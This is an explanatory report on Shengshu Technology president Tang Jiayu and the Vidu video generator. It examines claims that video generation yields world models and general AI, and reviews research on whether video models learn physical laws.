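# Tang Jiayu on video generation as a path to world models and general AI

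## Tang Jiayu, Shengshu and the meaning of "world model"

Tang Jiayu (唐家渝) is co-founder and president of Shengshu Technology, a Beijing company whose main product is Vidu, an AI system that turns written descriptions into short videos. Tang has spoken publicly about how video generation models, and multimodal models more generally (models that take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video), might learn how the physical world behaves. OpenAI expressed a similar idea in the title of its 2024 report on the video generator Sora, "Video generation models as world simulators". People often connect this idea with two larger ones: that a video generator is, or can become, a "world model", and that this approach leads to general AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

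Tang holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from Tsinghua University. Most of Shengshu's core staff also came from Tsinghua when the company started in March 2023, according to Newsgd's *Tsinghua unveils China's first Sora-level text-to-video large model Vidu to combat OpenAI*. Tang had earlier worked at RealAI, an AI security company. RealAI (2025) says it grew out of Tsinghua's AI institute in July 2018. 钟 (2026) reports in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* that RealAI then helped incubate Shengshu, alongside Ant Group and Baidu's venture fund.

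People other than Tang have done most of the science at Shengshu. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor, is chief scientist, and Bao Fan, Zhu's former doctoral student, is chief technology officer. Some accounts, including Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, name only Zhu as founder. Tang was the first chief executive. In March 2025 Luo Yihang, previously head of the AI unit at ByteDance's cloud business, took over that job along with research, products and sales, and Tang became president, in charge of strategy, branding, finance and administration (Zhang, 2025, *Shengshu Technology Appoints Former ByteDance AI Executive as CEO*).

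Tang still appears to hold the post. An undated NeuronFeed profile, written after the company's April 2026 funding round, names Tang as co-founder and president. In an August 2026 business story, 钟 lists only Zhu, Bao and Luo as leaders, but such a short list is weak evidence that Tang has left. 钟 also reports that Shengshu had raised close to 6 billion yuan in little more than half a year and was considering a Hong Kong listing, so anything its executives said about where video leads was also reaching investors.

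Tsinghua and Shengshu unveiled Vidu on 27 April 2024 at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, according to ICCSD's *China-developed Text-to-video Large AI Model Unveiled in Beijing* (2024). OpenAI had shown Sora two months before. Vidu could generate a clip of up to 16 seconds at 1080p (full high definition) in one go. By August, when sign-up was open worldwide, Cen's *New Chinese Text-to-Video AI Model Launched* (2024) gave the limit as 32 seconds. *Vidu* (2024), the developers' technical report, judged the system comparable to Sora "to some extent". The developers had no access to Sora, so they ran OpenAI's published prompts through Vidu and compared the clips with Sora's.

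### How a diffusion video model works

Vidu is a diffusion model, which learns to produce data by learning to remove noise from it. A separate network, an autoencoder, first compresses each training video in space and time, leaving a much smaller array of numbers for the main model to handle. The main model divides that array into 3D patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. Every video also needs a description, and there were too many to label by hand, so the developers first trained a captioning model to recognize movement and change, then used it to caption the whole training set.

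Then comes the noise. Call the compressed clip $x_0$. The procedure degrades it over many small steps, each of which scales the clip down slightly and adds random (Gaussian) noise:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right), \qquad \alpha_t + \beta_t = 1.$$

By the last step almost nothing of the clip is left. Because sums of Gaussian noise are also Gaussian, the clip at step $t$ can be computed directly from the original clip $x_0$ as $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the first $t$ values of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ is a single draw of noise.

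A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy clip, the step number $t$ and the caption $c$, and returns an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the squared error as small as possible on average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2.$$

*All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) gives the objective in this form for still images, and Vidu uses the same kind of noise-predicting network for video.

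To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise, estimates how much of it is noise given the user's text, removes a little, and repeats. It uses the text at every step, which steers the estimate towards clips that fit the description. Before this process starts, Vidu rewrites the user's request in wording closer to its training captions. Finally, the autoencoder expands the cleaned-up array into a video.

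The network in the middle is U-ViT, which Bao Fan, Zhu Jun and five colleagues published in September 2022, half a year before Shengshu was founded. Tang was not an author. U-ViT combines features of two older designs. Like a vision transformer, it treats patches of an image as tokens in a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and it adds the step number and the text as further tokens. Like U-Net, the convolutional network that most diffusion models then used, it has long skip connections, which carry fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. Image quality got worse when the researchers left these connections out. The transformer design also helps with video because it accepts sequences of varying length, so one model can handle a single frame or 16 seconds.

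U-ViT came before DiT, the design behind Sora. Newsgd repeats the claim that U-ViT was the world's first architecture to combine diffusion with a transformer, but this is too strong, because Bao and colleagues themselves discuss two earlier combinations, GenViT and VQ-Diffusion.

The training objective contains no physics. It is the squared error between two arrays of random numbers, with no terms for mass, gravity or momentum and no list of objects. Training discourages the network from showing a cup sinking through a table only to the extent that recorded cups don't do that. The early evidence for U-ViT didn't measure physics either. Its main result was a record on FID, a score of how closely generated images match real ones in their overall statistics.

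The objective can reward physics indirectly. When a network has to clean up a half-noised clip of a cup falling off a table, it will estimate the later frames better if it has learned something about where falling cups go. What it has learned could be close to a general rule about acceleration or a patchwork of particular cups and tables, and if both work equally well on the training clips, the squared error can't be used to distinguish them. The objective rewards learning everything else in recorded video in the same way. Vidu learned film cuts, camera moves and cartoon styles from its data. In one of the developers' demonstrations, the same training produced both a dollop of cream dropping onto a dessert and a miniature polar bear appearing among icebergs.

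### Three uses of "world model"

Whether such a system counts as a world model depends on who uses the term. 亿邦动力网's *从视频到世界模型 生数科技在造具身智能的通用大脑* (2026), a trade-press article about Shengshu, attributes part of the industry's disagreement to the lack of a common standard. 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了*, a November 2026 survey of the field, describes companies moving from world models "for people to watch" to world models for machines to use. But it also cites a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ranking of 16 world models in which a video generator, Kling 4.0, is first.

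Given a sentence about someone pushing a cup off a table, a *generator* returns a clip in which the cup falls convincingly. The user can ask for a hard push in words but cannot set the force directly, and the clip succeeds if a viewer finds it believable. In probabilistic terms, the model draws a sample from $p(\text{video} \mid \text{text})$.

An *interactive simulator* takes the present state of the table and a particular push, and returns what happens next: $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s$ is the state and $a$ the action. A shove sends the cup over the edge when a nudge would not, and a push near the rim may tip it where a push near the base would make it slide. The test is to hold the scene fixed, change the push, and see whether the outcome changes in the right way, so one good clip proves little. Huawei Cloud advertises this kind of ability for a robotics model it released in November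 2026, which is meant to predict whether a pushed cup will slide or topple.

A *planner* uses such predictions to choose actions. A robot arm that must leave the cup a centimetre from the edge can try twenty pushes in the model, carry out the one with the best predicted result, look, and correct. Strictly speaking, the world model only makes the predictions, and the planner uses them to choose. This use is more demanding than the others in that a small error in how far the cup slides, which a viewer would forgive, can make the arm knock it onto the floor. It is less demanding in that the arm doesn't need the pattern on the china or the light on the glaze, which a generator has to get right.

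Baidu has proposed a similar test for world models. According to 钛媒体, it has two minimum conditions. Causality means that the model works forward from the present state to the next moment, and interactivity means that what follows must change when a vehicle acts. Accuracy when transferred to the real world, stability over long runs and speed count as extra merits. Baidu drew up the list while launching its own driving simulator, and its own figures are so far the only evidence that the simulator passes, but the two conditions are still useful. Vidu, as its developers described it in 2024, would struggle to meet either. It removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can affect earlier ones, and it accepts no actions as input except through text. It could continue a scene from a given opening frame, which is nearer to prediction, but the developers called this an initial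 experiment and ran it at lower resolution. Shengshu's later products, which Luo divides into world generation, real-time interaction and world action, correspond fairly well to the three uses.

From here on, "world model" means a model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. This covers the simulator and the part of the planner that makes predictions. A generator that only turns text into clips meets half of the definition, since it predicts change but not in response to actions.

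### Three claims that are easy to run together

Statements about video and general AI tend to shift from one claim to another, often within a sentence, so naming the claims helps keep them separate. The names and wording do not come from Tang.

The *regularities claim* is that training a model to generate video makes it learn physical regularities, and more so with scale. Physical regularities are stable patterns in how things move and interact, such as falling, colliding and continuing to exist when hidden. Scale means the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power. Vidu's developers took a version of this position in 2024. They conceded in *Vidu* that interactions between subjects "sometimes deviate from physical laws" and said they believed further scaling could address this, but they offered no measurements to support that belief.

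The *world-model claim* is that such a video model is a world model or can be developed into one. The *general-AI claim* is that this route leads to general AI, either as one of several contributions or as a necessary part.

A video model might learn the regularities in how cups fall and still be unable to predict what a harder push would do, because recorded video shows only the pushes that people happened to make and film, with no record of the force. Learning to predict the effects of different actions may take a different kind of data. Nvidia's robot model GR00T 2, which started from a video model called Cosmos, was trained to predict future frames and robot actions together. According to 钛媒体, its developers used some 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots, where the actions are recorded along with the pictures. This supports the claim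 that a video model can be developed into a world model, but gives much less support to the claim that it already is one.

One can also accept the world-model claim and reject the general-AI claim without contradiction. A simulator good enough to train a robot arm might be useless for resolving a contract dispute or proving a theorem. Baidu built its simulator to test driverless cars, which can be worthwhile regardless of any theory of general AI.

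The claim about general AI has a weak form and a strong form, which require very different evidence. The weak form, that video will contribute something, is hard to deny and nearly impossible to refute. The strong form is that video generation is necessary, and a system that reached general AI without learning to generate video would disprove it. Results from general-purpose models already give some reason to doubt the strong form. 钛媒体 reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is not a video generator, succeeded on 64.9% of a simulated test for two-armed robots, up from 27.6% for the previous version. A simulated robot test is far from general AI, but anyone who holds the strong form has to explain such scores.

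## What Tang has claimed, and how far the claims go

Tang spoke to the press several times in 2024, as chief executive, mostly about how soon Vidu could catch up with Sora. The reported remarks also cover computing power and customers. Tang does not say in any of them that video models learn physical regularities, are world models or lead to general AI. Those arguments come from Zhu Jun, Luo Yihang and company announcements, mostly in 2026. Press reports tend to include only a sentence or two from Tang at a time, so the absence of these claims is weak evidence about what Tang believes.

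### Catching up with Sora

Soon after OpenAI showed Sora, the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心 interviewed Tang and Zhu. ChinAI's *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?*, by the political scientist Jeff Ding, summarizes the interview in English. Tang passed on an industry estimate that "relatively sufficient" resources for such a system were about 10,000 Nvidia A-series chips. Shengshu might need fewer because it had experience speeding up large-model training. For comparison, Ding cites a rough calculation that ByteDance had 200,000 high-end chips.

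The interview also covered how an OpenAI motto, "when in doubt, scale it up", inspired Shengshu, and the company's choice of "native multi-modal" models, by which it meant models for images, 3D objects and video. Ding reports both as the company's views, not as Tang's alone. The motto is close to the regularities claim, but a company that only wanted to sell better clips would also have good reason to adopt it, since scale could bring sharper faces, longer clips or fewer physical errors, such as cups sinking through tables.

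Tang's firmest statement was a forecast made to Chinese media in March 2024: "It's certain that the model can reach Sora's level this year." Tang added that it was hard to say whether this would take three months or six. The quotation is from Sixth Tone's *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI's Sora* (2024). In *Sora Takes Another Step Forward*, Du and Guan (2024) printed the same forecast for Shengshu beside a bolder one from a rival, Aishi, which promised to overtake Sora's then-current level in three to six months. Both startups had just announced new funding.

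The forecast had a deadline, unlike most statements about video and general AI, but it didn't define "Sora's level". When Vidu appeared in April, its longest clips were 16 seconds, compared with Sora's 60. Chen Chen, a partner at the consultancy Analysys, told Chinese media that Sora was still far ahead in the length, diversity and richness of its videos. 钟 reports that the newer Vidu Q3 reached second place in the Artificial Analysis ranking of video generators when it came out in January 2026. That was a year after Tang's deadline, and a high ranking doesn't show whether the model has learned how things fall.

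Tang came closest to a claim about scaling in a conversation with the business outlet TMTPost, reported by Sun (2024) in *China-developed Text-to-video Large Model Launched for Global Users*. Tang compared Sora's stage of development to GPT-2 and thought that a company with enough engineering experience could surpass Sora. Tang also admitted that Chinese video generators lagged behind Sora and said it was uncertain when they would catch up. This is more cautious than "it's certain", but Sun doesn't date the conversation, so we can't tell whether Tang's confidence fell after March.

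GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, wrote fluent paragraphs but often became incoherent. Its successor, GPT-3, was about a hundred times larger and could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. One could conclude that video models are one or two rounds of scaling away from a similar jump. OpenAI's Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles used the analogy in roughly this way, but compared Sora to GPT-1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*. The article also reports that OpenAI saw Sora as a foundation for simulating the real world, and therefore as a crucial step towards general AI. Sun reports that Tang concluded Sora was still early enough to be overtaken. That conclusion is consistent with the regularities claim but does not assert it.

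Tang's other appearances were promotional. *Chinese Startup Shengshu AI Launches Sora-Like Text-to-Video Tool* (Zhang, 2024) describes Tang demonstrating Vidu for anime, comics and games at the ChinaJoy trade fair in July. According to Biz Focus Hub, a weak source that rewrote a CNBC report, Tang, then chief executive, also said that advertisers, animators and other businesses were already paying for Vidu.

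All of this served Tang's commercial interest. Promising to match the market leader helps a chief executive raise money, and Tang's later post as president includes finance and branding. But the larger claims would have served the same interest, perhaps better, so commercial motive alone doesn't explain why the reported remarks don't include them. The reporters may have asked only about Sora.

The same Biz Focus Hub article quotes Bao Fan, the chief technology officer, on a feature that merges three images into one video. Bao said the team had recognized visual consistency as "the issue early on" and set out to solve it thoroughly. Consistency here means that a face or a jacket looks the same from one frame to the next. Real objects also keep their identity over time, so consistency overlaps with one physical regularity, but a model could preserve every detail of a cup's pattern while showing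 the cup falling upwards. Bao's remark is about making a usable product and gives little support to any of the three claims.

### From video to general AI, step by step

Four premises must hold for video to lead to general AI. Tang's remarks touch on only the third. Zhu and the company have stated the first and fourth. None of them has stated the second, so this report has to supply it.

The first premise is that video records things that text leaves out. People who write that a cup fell off a table rarely describe how it sped up as it fell. A video at 24 frames per second shows the fall from a table 75 centimetres high in about nine frames, and because of gravity, the cup drops about 1.7 centimetres further in each frame than in the one before.

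Zhu makes a broader version of this point in 科技日报's *世界模型：AI通向物理现实的钥匙* (2026). Zhu argues that language models work with symbols and learn mainly from associations in text, so they lack a real grasp of weight, hardness and collision, which comes from physical interaction. This is a fair criticism of text, but part of it also applies to video. A sealed box looks the same full or empty until someone lifts it. A camera records only the effects of weight, so a model that learns from video has to infer the weight itself.

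The second premise is that a model can't generate video well without learning these regularities. The training objective gives some support for this. The best possible noise predictor, $\epsilon^*$, returns the average of all the noise that could have produced the noisy clip $x_t$, given the caption $c$. Since $x_t$ is a known mixture of clip and noise, this also fixes the best estimate of the clean clip $x_0$:

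$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, c] = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon^*(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible clean clip is

$$p(x_0 \mid x_t, c) \propto p(x_t \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid c).$$

The factor $p(x_t \mid x_0)$ describes only the added noise. Everything about cups and tables is in $p(x_0 \mid c)$, the distribution of recorded clips that fit the caption. If recorded cups accelerate as they fall, a perfect predictor must reflect that.

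A real network's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon^* - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, averaged over the training clips. A cup falling at a speed that nobody filmed adds almost nothing to that average, so a network could handle it badly and still come close to the minimum. The premise therefore holds for an ideal network on familiar cases, but it gives no guarantee about unfamiliar ones, where knowing a general rule would matter most.

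Scaling, the third premise, is supposed to close the gap. A larger network can come closer to $\epsilon^*$, and more footage leaves fewer situations unfilmed. Vidu's developers hoped in 2024 that scaling would work this way, and the motto about scaling up suggests the same hope. But the average error can also fall because texture, lighting and faces improve, so only experiments can show how much a network learns about falling cups.

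The fourth premise connects all this to general AI, and the reasoning for it is Zhu's. Zhu says that present AI systems have disconnected abilities, while real general intelligence has to understand the world, imagine futures and take action in one loop. Zhu considers world models the core of that loop because they let a system rehearse the consequences of an action before taking it. Tang makes no comparable argument in the reported remarks, and doesn't call video sufficient, necessary or even helpful for general AI.

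### Zhu Jun's five levels

At Vidu's launch in April 2024, Zhu said the model could generate scenes consistent with the laws of physics, according to Sixth Tone. Newsgd lists simulation of the real physical world among the improvements Zhu described. Zhu was making the regularities claim in a stronger form than the developers' own technical report supported. Launch statements about Vidu and physics that reports attribute to "Shengshu" are therefore likely to be Zhu's rather than Tang's.

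By 2026 Zhu had a more elaborate account, a roadmap with five levels:

- L1, world generation
- L2, interaction with the world
- L3, action in the world
- L4, an autonomous world agent
- L5, a "world organizer"

The first two levels correspond roughly to the generator and the interactive simulator, and at the third, a planner's predictions turn into movement. 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？李飞飞、朱军等如何解读？* (September 2026) summarizes the roadmap. It describes existing systems as touching (触及) the first three levels, which does not mean those levels are finished, and leaves L4 and L5 for future breakthroughs.

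Zhu calls L1 the base of the whole system and its most essential part. Zhu told 科技日报 that once it works, progress to interaction and action becomes much smoother, and compared this to people learning a skill by first forming a basic understanding of the world and then refining their movements with more real data. The analogy is doubtful because infants watch and act together, and part of what they learn about weight comes from lifting things. If action is needed to learn the basics, a base made from recorded video will have gaps that later training has to fill. Zhu is betting that action isn't needed, in which case robots that start from a good video model should need much less data of their own.

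Zhu says that general intelligence needs the loop of understanding, imagination and action, that world models carry the loop, and that world generation is the base of world models. Taken literally, these statements make world generation necessary for general AI, which is close to the strong form of the general-AI claim. In one sentence, though, Zhu calls general world models "an important direction" towards general AI, which leaves room for other routes. The statements are also about world generation, not video generation specifically. Zhu set up Shengshu to build general models with video as the main type of data, not the only one, so a system that generated some other representation of the world could still fit the roadmap.

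Zhu doesn't treat video generation as sufficient. Four levels lie above it. The robot model Motus2 used about 130,000 hours of first-person human recordings and more than 100 hours of robot movements.

### Luo Yihang and the 2026 funding

Luo starts from a similar contrast with language. *生数科技骆怡航：从理解语言到理解世界，通用世界模型开启 AI 发展新主线* (2026), a July article in 中金在线 on Luo's views, argues for world models on the grounds that the real world is a complex system in constant change, not a static store of written knowledge. It adds that language models can now reason, use tools and carry out tasks on their own, but that understanding language is not enough for games, robots and driverless cars.

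In July 2026 Luo said that interactive video generation is not in itself a world model. Bamboo Works' *After mastering pixels, AIGC delves into physical laws and embodied action*, however, calls Vidu a "generative world model" and treats the user's ability to change a video while the system generates it as a mark of world models. Luo's distinction is better, because a system can respond instantly to a user and still get wrong what happens when an object is pushed.

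In August 钟 reported that Luo had also claimed that video generation and robotics share a single way of modelling space, time, causality and action. This is compatible with the July statement if the shared base is, or is meant to become, a world model, and Vidu is one product built on it. But it makes the world-model claim harder to test, since good clips from Vidu would then count as evidence for the base without showing that it predicts the effects of actions.

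The company used similar reasoning to raise money. On 10 April 2026 Shengshu announced a round of 2 billion yuan, about $293 million, led by Alibaba Cloud. According to Reuters' *Chinese Startup Raises $293 Million to Tackle AGI with World Model* (2026), the money was for a "general world model" that would process sensory information to simulate human perception and interaction. The company described this as a step towards general AI "in physical environments", a qualification that narrows the claim a good deal.

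TechSoda's *阿里雲領投生數科技B輪融資,搶進通用世界模型與實體AI應用* adds the company's reason, that models trained mainly on text have a limited understanding of physical laws, and its plan to use vision, hearing and touch. Ordinary video doesn't record touch, so even in its pitch to investors the company treats video as insufficient for the model it wants to build. The pitch also suited the market. 科技日报 cites CB Insights figures that put disclosed funding for physical AI, which includes robotics, at $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025. In 2024 the attractive promise was to match Sora, which OpenAI has since discontinued.

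The company's later position keeps the multimodal models and the ambition to scale that Tang described in 2024, and adds interaction, robots and an explicit route to general AI. Tang's reported remarks made no claim about world models, so the later position doesn't correct them on that subject. The company has, however, revised the hope in the 2024 technical report that scaling would fix Vidu's physical errors, and now plans to add touch and recorded actions as well as more video. As head of strategy, Tang may well have helped to shape the change, but Reuters and TechSoda attribute the April plan to the company, and Zhu and Luo have made the fuller arguments for it.

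## Whether video models learn how the physical world works

Zhu and Vidu's developers have made the regularities claim, but Tang does not go that far in his reported remarks. Testing the claim properly requires knowing what the training videos contained, which outsiders don't know for commercial generators. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by simulating all the physics videos themselves. The team, mainly at ByteDance and Tsinghua, released this early result in November 2024. Their largest model had 456 million parameters, while some openly available video generators now have billions.

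Their simulated world was a flat square, 10 units on each side, with plain coloured balls. In one set-up a ball moved at constant speed, in another two balls collided without losing energy, and in a third a ball moving sideways fell under gravity. Each clip had 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. The researchers trained diffusion models similar in design to Sora on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. A model received the first three frames, enough to work out how fast each ball was moving, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the simulator's:

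$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t-\hat v^i_t\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ the set of usable frames, $v$ the speed in the generated video and $\hat v$ the true speed. A sharp, well-lit ball in the wrong place scores badly on this measure.

### Familiar cases, unfamiliar speeds and new combinations

The training balls moved at 1 to 4 units per second. The models did very well on new clips within that range, and scaling helped. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and least data to 0.012 with a 310-million-parameter model and 3 million clips. Even real clips had an error of 0.010 because the measuring program was slightly imprecise, so the models had little room left to improve.

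The out-of-distribution test used balls slower than 0.8, faster than 4.5, or of unfamiliar sizes. The same large model's error on this test was 0.427, about 35 times higher. More training data didn't reliably help. A mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358, as the training set grew from 30,000 clips to 3 million. Using the 456-million-parameter model brought no improvement either.

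Results were more hopeful for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a second simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each type of scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible types. They kept ten types for testing and asked ten people to judge whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws. The model produced abnormal videos 67% of the time after training on 6 types of scene, 18% after training on 30, and 10% after training on 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 types produced abnormal videos 24% of the time.

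The six-type training set already included interactions between every pair of the eight objects, but that was not enough for a model to handle four objects together. The researchers conclude that variety of combinations matters more than volume of data. That is plausible, but the number of clips also rose from 0.6 million to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and volume.

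The same experiment shows that a video's realistic appearance can reveal little about whether it follows the laws of physics. The share of abnormal videos, which broke those laws, fell from 67% to 10%, but SSIM, a standard score of how closely frames match the true video, rose only from 0.943 to 0.951.

### A ball at constant speed

A ball at constant speed follows

$$x = x_0 + vt.$$

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested it on speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. A ball moving at 1.5 travels from $x_0$ to $x_0 + 0.3$ over the first three frames. A model that has learned the rule puts the ball at $x_0 + 1.5 \times 2 = x_0 + 3$ after two seconds. A model that copies the nearest training speed moves the ball at 2.5 for the remaining 1.8 seconds and puts it at $x_0 + 0.3 + 4.5 = x_0 + 4.8$, which is too far by nearly a fifth of the width of the simulated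 world. For a ball at speed 3, which is within the training range, both models predict $x_0 + 6$, so no number of tests at speeds covered in training could distinguish them.

The real models behaved more like the copier. In their videos, slow balls sped up towards the range of speeds used in training. When the researchers added mirror-image clips to the training data, so that balls moved in both directions, some slow balls moving right suddenly turned round after the third frame. The researchers call this behaviour "case-based", meaning the model imitates the most similar training clip.

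Similarity of velocity can't fully explain the reversal. A ball moving right at 1.5 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any ball moving left, so a model that simply copied the closest velocity would never reverse the ball's direction. The network must be comparing clips in some other way. In tests that set one attribute against another, the models preserved colour most strongly, then size, then speed, then shape. One model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases.

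The models also interpolated between known cases, which is more than copying stored clips but less than knowing a law that holds at any speed. When the training data had a wide gap in speeds, from 1.25 to 3.75, a model shifted the missing speeds towards one end of the gap or the other. When the gap was narrower, it got most of them right. In collisions, the errors stayed small as long as training examples surrounded the new combination of speeds.

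The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, states that video generation fails to learn physical laws even with scaling. The paper's wording, that scaling alone is insufficient, fits the evidence better because more varied training helped with new combinations.

### Bigger models, real scenes and more variety

Kang and colleagues checked whether their models did poorly because they were too small and had never seen ordinary video. They fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on internet video, on the constant-speed task. Its out-of-distribution error was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for their own mid-sized model. But it was also worse on familiar speeds (0.051 against 0.014), so it may have adapted badly to plain coloured balls. The result doesn't support that explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a much larger model would do better.

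Using artificial scenes could bias the results either way. Plain balls on an empty background should be easier to predict than a kitchen, since no textures or shadows distract from the motion. But a model that has seen only balls has fewer chances to learn that the same rule governs cars, cups and cats. Kang's team tested only simulated scenes, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

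The strongest reply is that the models trained on too little variety, and the study partly supports it. Abnormal videos became much rarer as the number of combinations grew, and the models interpolated well. If internet video covers the range of most everyday situations, a generator may seldom need to extrapolate. Bingyi Kang allowed for something like this, writing on X that "an overfitted world model is possible" for a specific scenario with good enough data coverage, according to The Decoder. Such a model would be useful for a factory robot on one production line, but the approach is less promising for a general simulator, because the number of combinations of speeds, objects, camera angles and goals grows far faster than anyone can film them.

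Changing the training may work where adding data doesn't. *PhysRVG* (2026) describes physics-aware reinforcement learning, in which a video model gets feedback on the motion it generates. The method tracks objects and detects collisions from sudden jumps in acceleration. The model trained on simple pendulums, such as a clock pendulum or a single swinging ball, and the researchers report that the behaviour carried over to new cases. The evidence for this is a set of example videos, without the error measurements that Kang's team made. Even if the result holds up, it supports only a modified version of the regularities claim, in which the model needs explicit feedback about physics as well as training to generate video.

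### A newer physics benchmark

Newer benchmarks test finished video generators on a wider range of physics. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) has 250 prompts, each with an expected physical outcome, covering 13 laws of solids, fluids and optics. People rated videos from eight models by answering questions about what was visible in them. Lin's team chose this design because earlier benchmarks often gave one coarse score that didn't show which law a model had broken, relied on tired or biased raters, or used automated judges that assessed physics poorly.

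Ratings by eye are less strict than the speed measurements Kang's team made, because a falling cup can look convincing even if its acceleration is wrong. They also can't settle whether models learn rules or copy examples unless the raters know which of the 250 prompts describe something unfamiliar to the model being tested.

A human baseline would not help much on tests like these, because people can't draw the exact path of a falling cup either. A recording of the real event is a better standard. Kang's team had this standard in their true clips, which had an error of 0.010.

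### Puzzles the models were not trained for

Researchers have also tested whether video models can solve visual problems by drawing the answer. In *Thinking with Video*, a paper for the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's Sora 2 geometry puzzles, pattern puzzles, mazes and written questions. They compared it with leading vision-language models of 2025 (language models that also take images) but not with people, so the scores don't show how far Sora 2 was from human performance.

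On 1,050 "eyeballing" puzzles, multiple-choice questions such as where two lines would meet if extended, Sora 2 scored highest at 40.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35.1%, GPT-5 at 29.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 26.5%. With five options, guessing would give about 20%. Sora 2's 40.2% comes from a majority vote over frames sampled throughout the video. The last frame alone gave 33.4%, below Claude's score. On finding where lines meet, Sora 2 scored 88%, while no other model passed 22%. On ray reflection, the puzzle closest to physics, it scored 32%, level with Gemini.

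The maze results resemble those of the ball experiment. Sora 2 drew a valid path through 20 of 50 square mazes but none of the 50 hexagonal or 50 circular ones. A general method of finding a path shouldn't depend so heavily on the shape of the walls, although the grading was so strict that a single red pixel on a wall counted as failure. Tong and colleagues mention earlier research by Thaddäus Wiedemer's group, who found that Google's Veo 3 could solve many tasks it had not specifically trained for, including mazes, though on small samples. In the supplement to *Thinking with Video*, the newer Veo 3.1 solved no mazes, and neither did Hailuo 2.3, Seedance 1.0 Pro or Wan 2.2.

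Sora 2 spoke the right answer to 98.9% of a set of written school maths problems, but the video model may not have solved them. Many generators, including Vidu, first have a language model rewrite the user's request. Tong and colleagues couldn't switch this off in Sora 2, so they tested another generator, Wan 2.5. On school maths, it wrote the correct answer 78.4% of the time with the rewriter and never without it. The video model had only displayed solutions that the language model worked out. In a physics test with written prompts, the rewriter could likewise add that a cup "falls and shatters", and the video model would get credit for a prediction it didn't make.

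### Does learning from video help a robot act?

The world-model claim depends on whether video models can predict the effects of actions, and the most relevant evidence comes from Zhu Jun's own team. *Motus* (Bi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines Wan 2.2, an openly available five-billion-parameter video generator, with a vision-language model and a network that produces robot actions.

Most video contains no record of actions, so the researchers made a substitute. They calculated how far each pixel moved between frames and compressed the result into 14 numbers, about as many as a typical robot's controls need. They used real action labels for a tenth of the data to keep these numbers, which they call latent actions, close to movements a robot could make. The August 2026 successor, *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used recorded hand movements instead and controlled real robots with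 two arms and jointed hands.

| Test | Baseline | Video-only pretraining | Video and action pretraining | Further robot-domain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus, 50 simulated tasks, tidy scenes | 72.8% | 82.9% | 88.7% | n/a |
| Motus, same tasks, randomized scenes | 77.0% | 81.9% | 87.0% | n/a |
| Motus2, five tasks on real robots | 0% | not reported | 51% | 84% |

In Motus, video-only pretraining raised average success by 10 percentage points in tidy scenes and 5 in scenes with randomized clutter and lighting, which supports the view that video helps. But some tasks got much worse. On picking up two bottles in tidy scenes, success fell from 58% to 7% after video-only pretraining, then rose to 96% once the model had also learned from latent actions. Every version had also trained on 27,500 demonstrations with robot actions, so video made those demonstrations more useful but didn't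 replace them. The main text of *Motus* also doesn't make clear whether the baseline kept Wan's original weights. If it did, the gain measures only the effect of the extra footage of people and robots, and general internet video may have contributed more than the table shows.

Motus2 meets this report's definition of a world model. It splits its task into three parts:

$$p(A,Z,Y\mid c)=\pi(A\mid c)\;\,p(Z\mid c,A)\;\,p(Y\mid c,A,Z).$$

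Given the situation $c$, the first part proposes a short series of actions $A$. The second, an interactive simulator, predicts the video $Z$ that would follow from them, and the third estimates how much progress $Y$ they would make on the task. Like Nvidia's GR00T 2, Motus2 was developed from a video generator, and how much the video training contributed to its abilities is still an open question.

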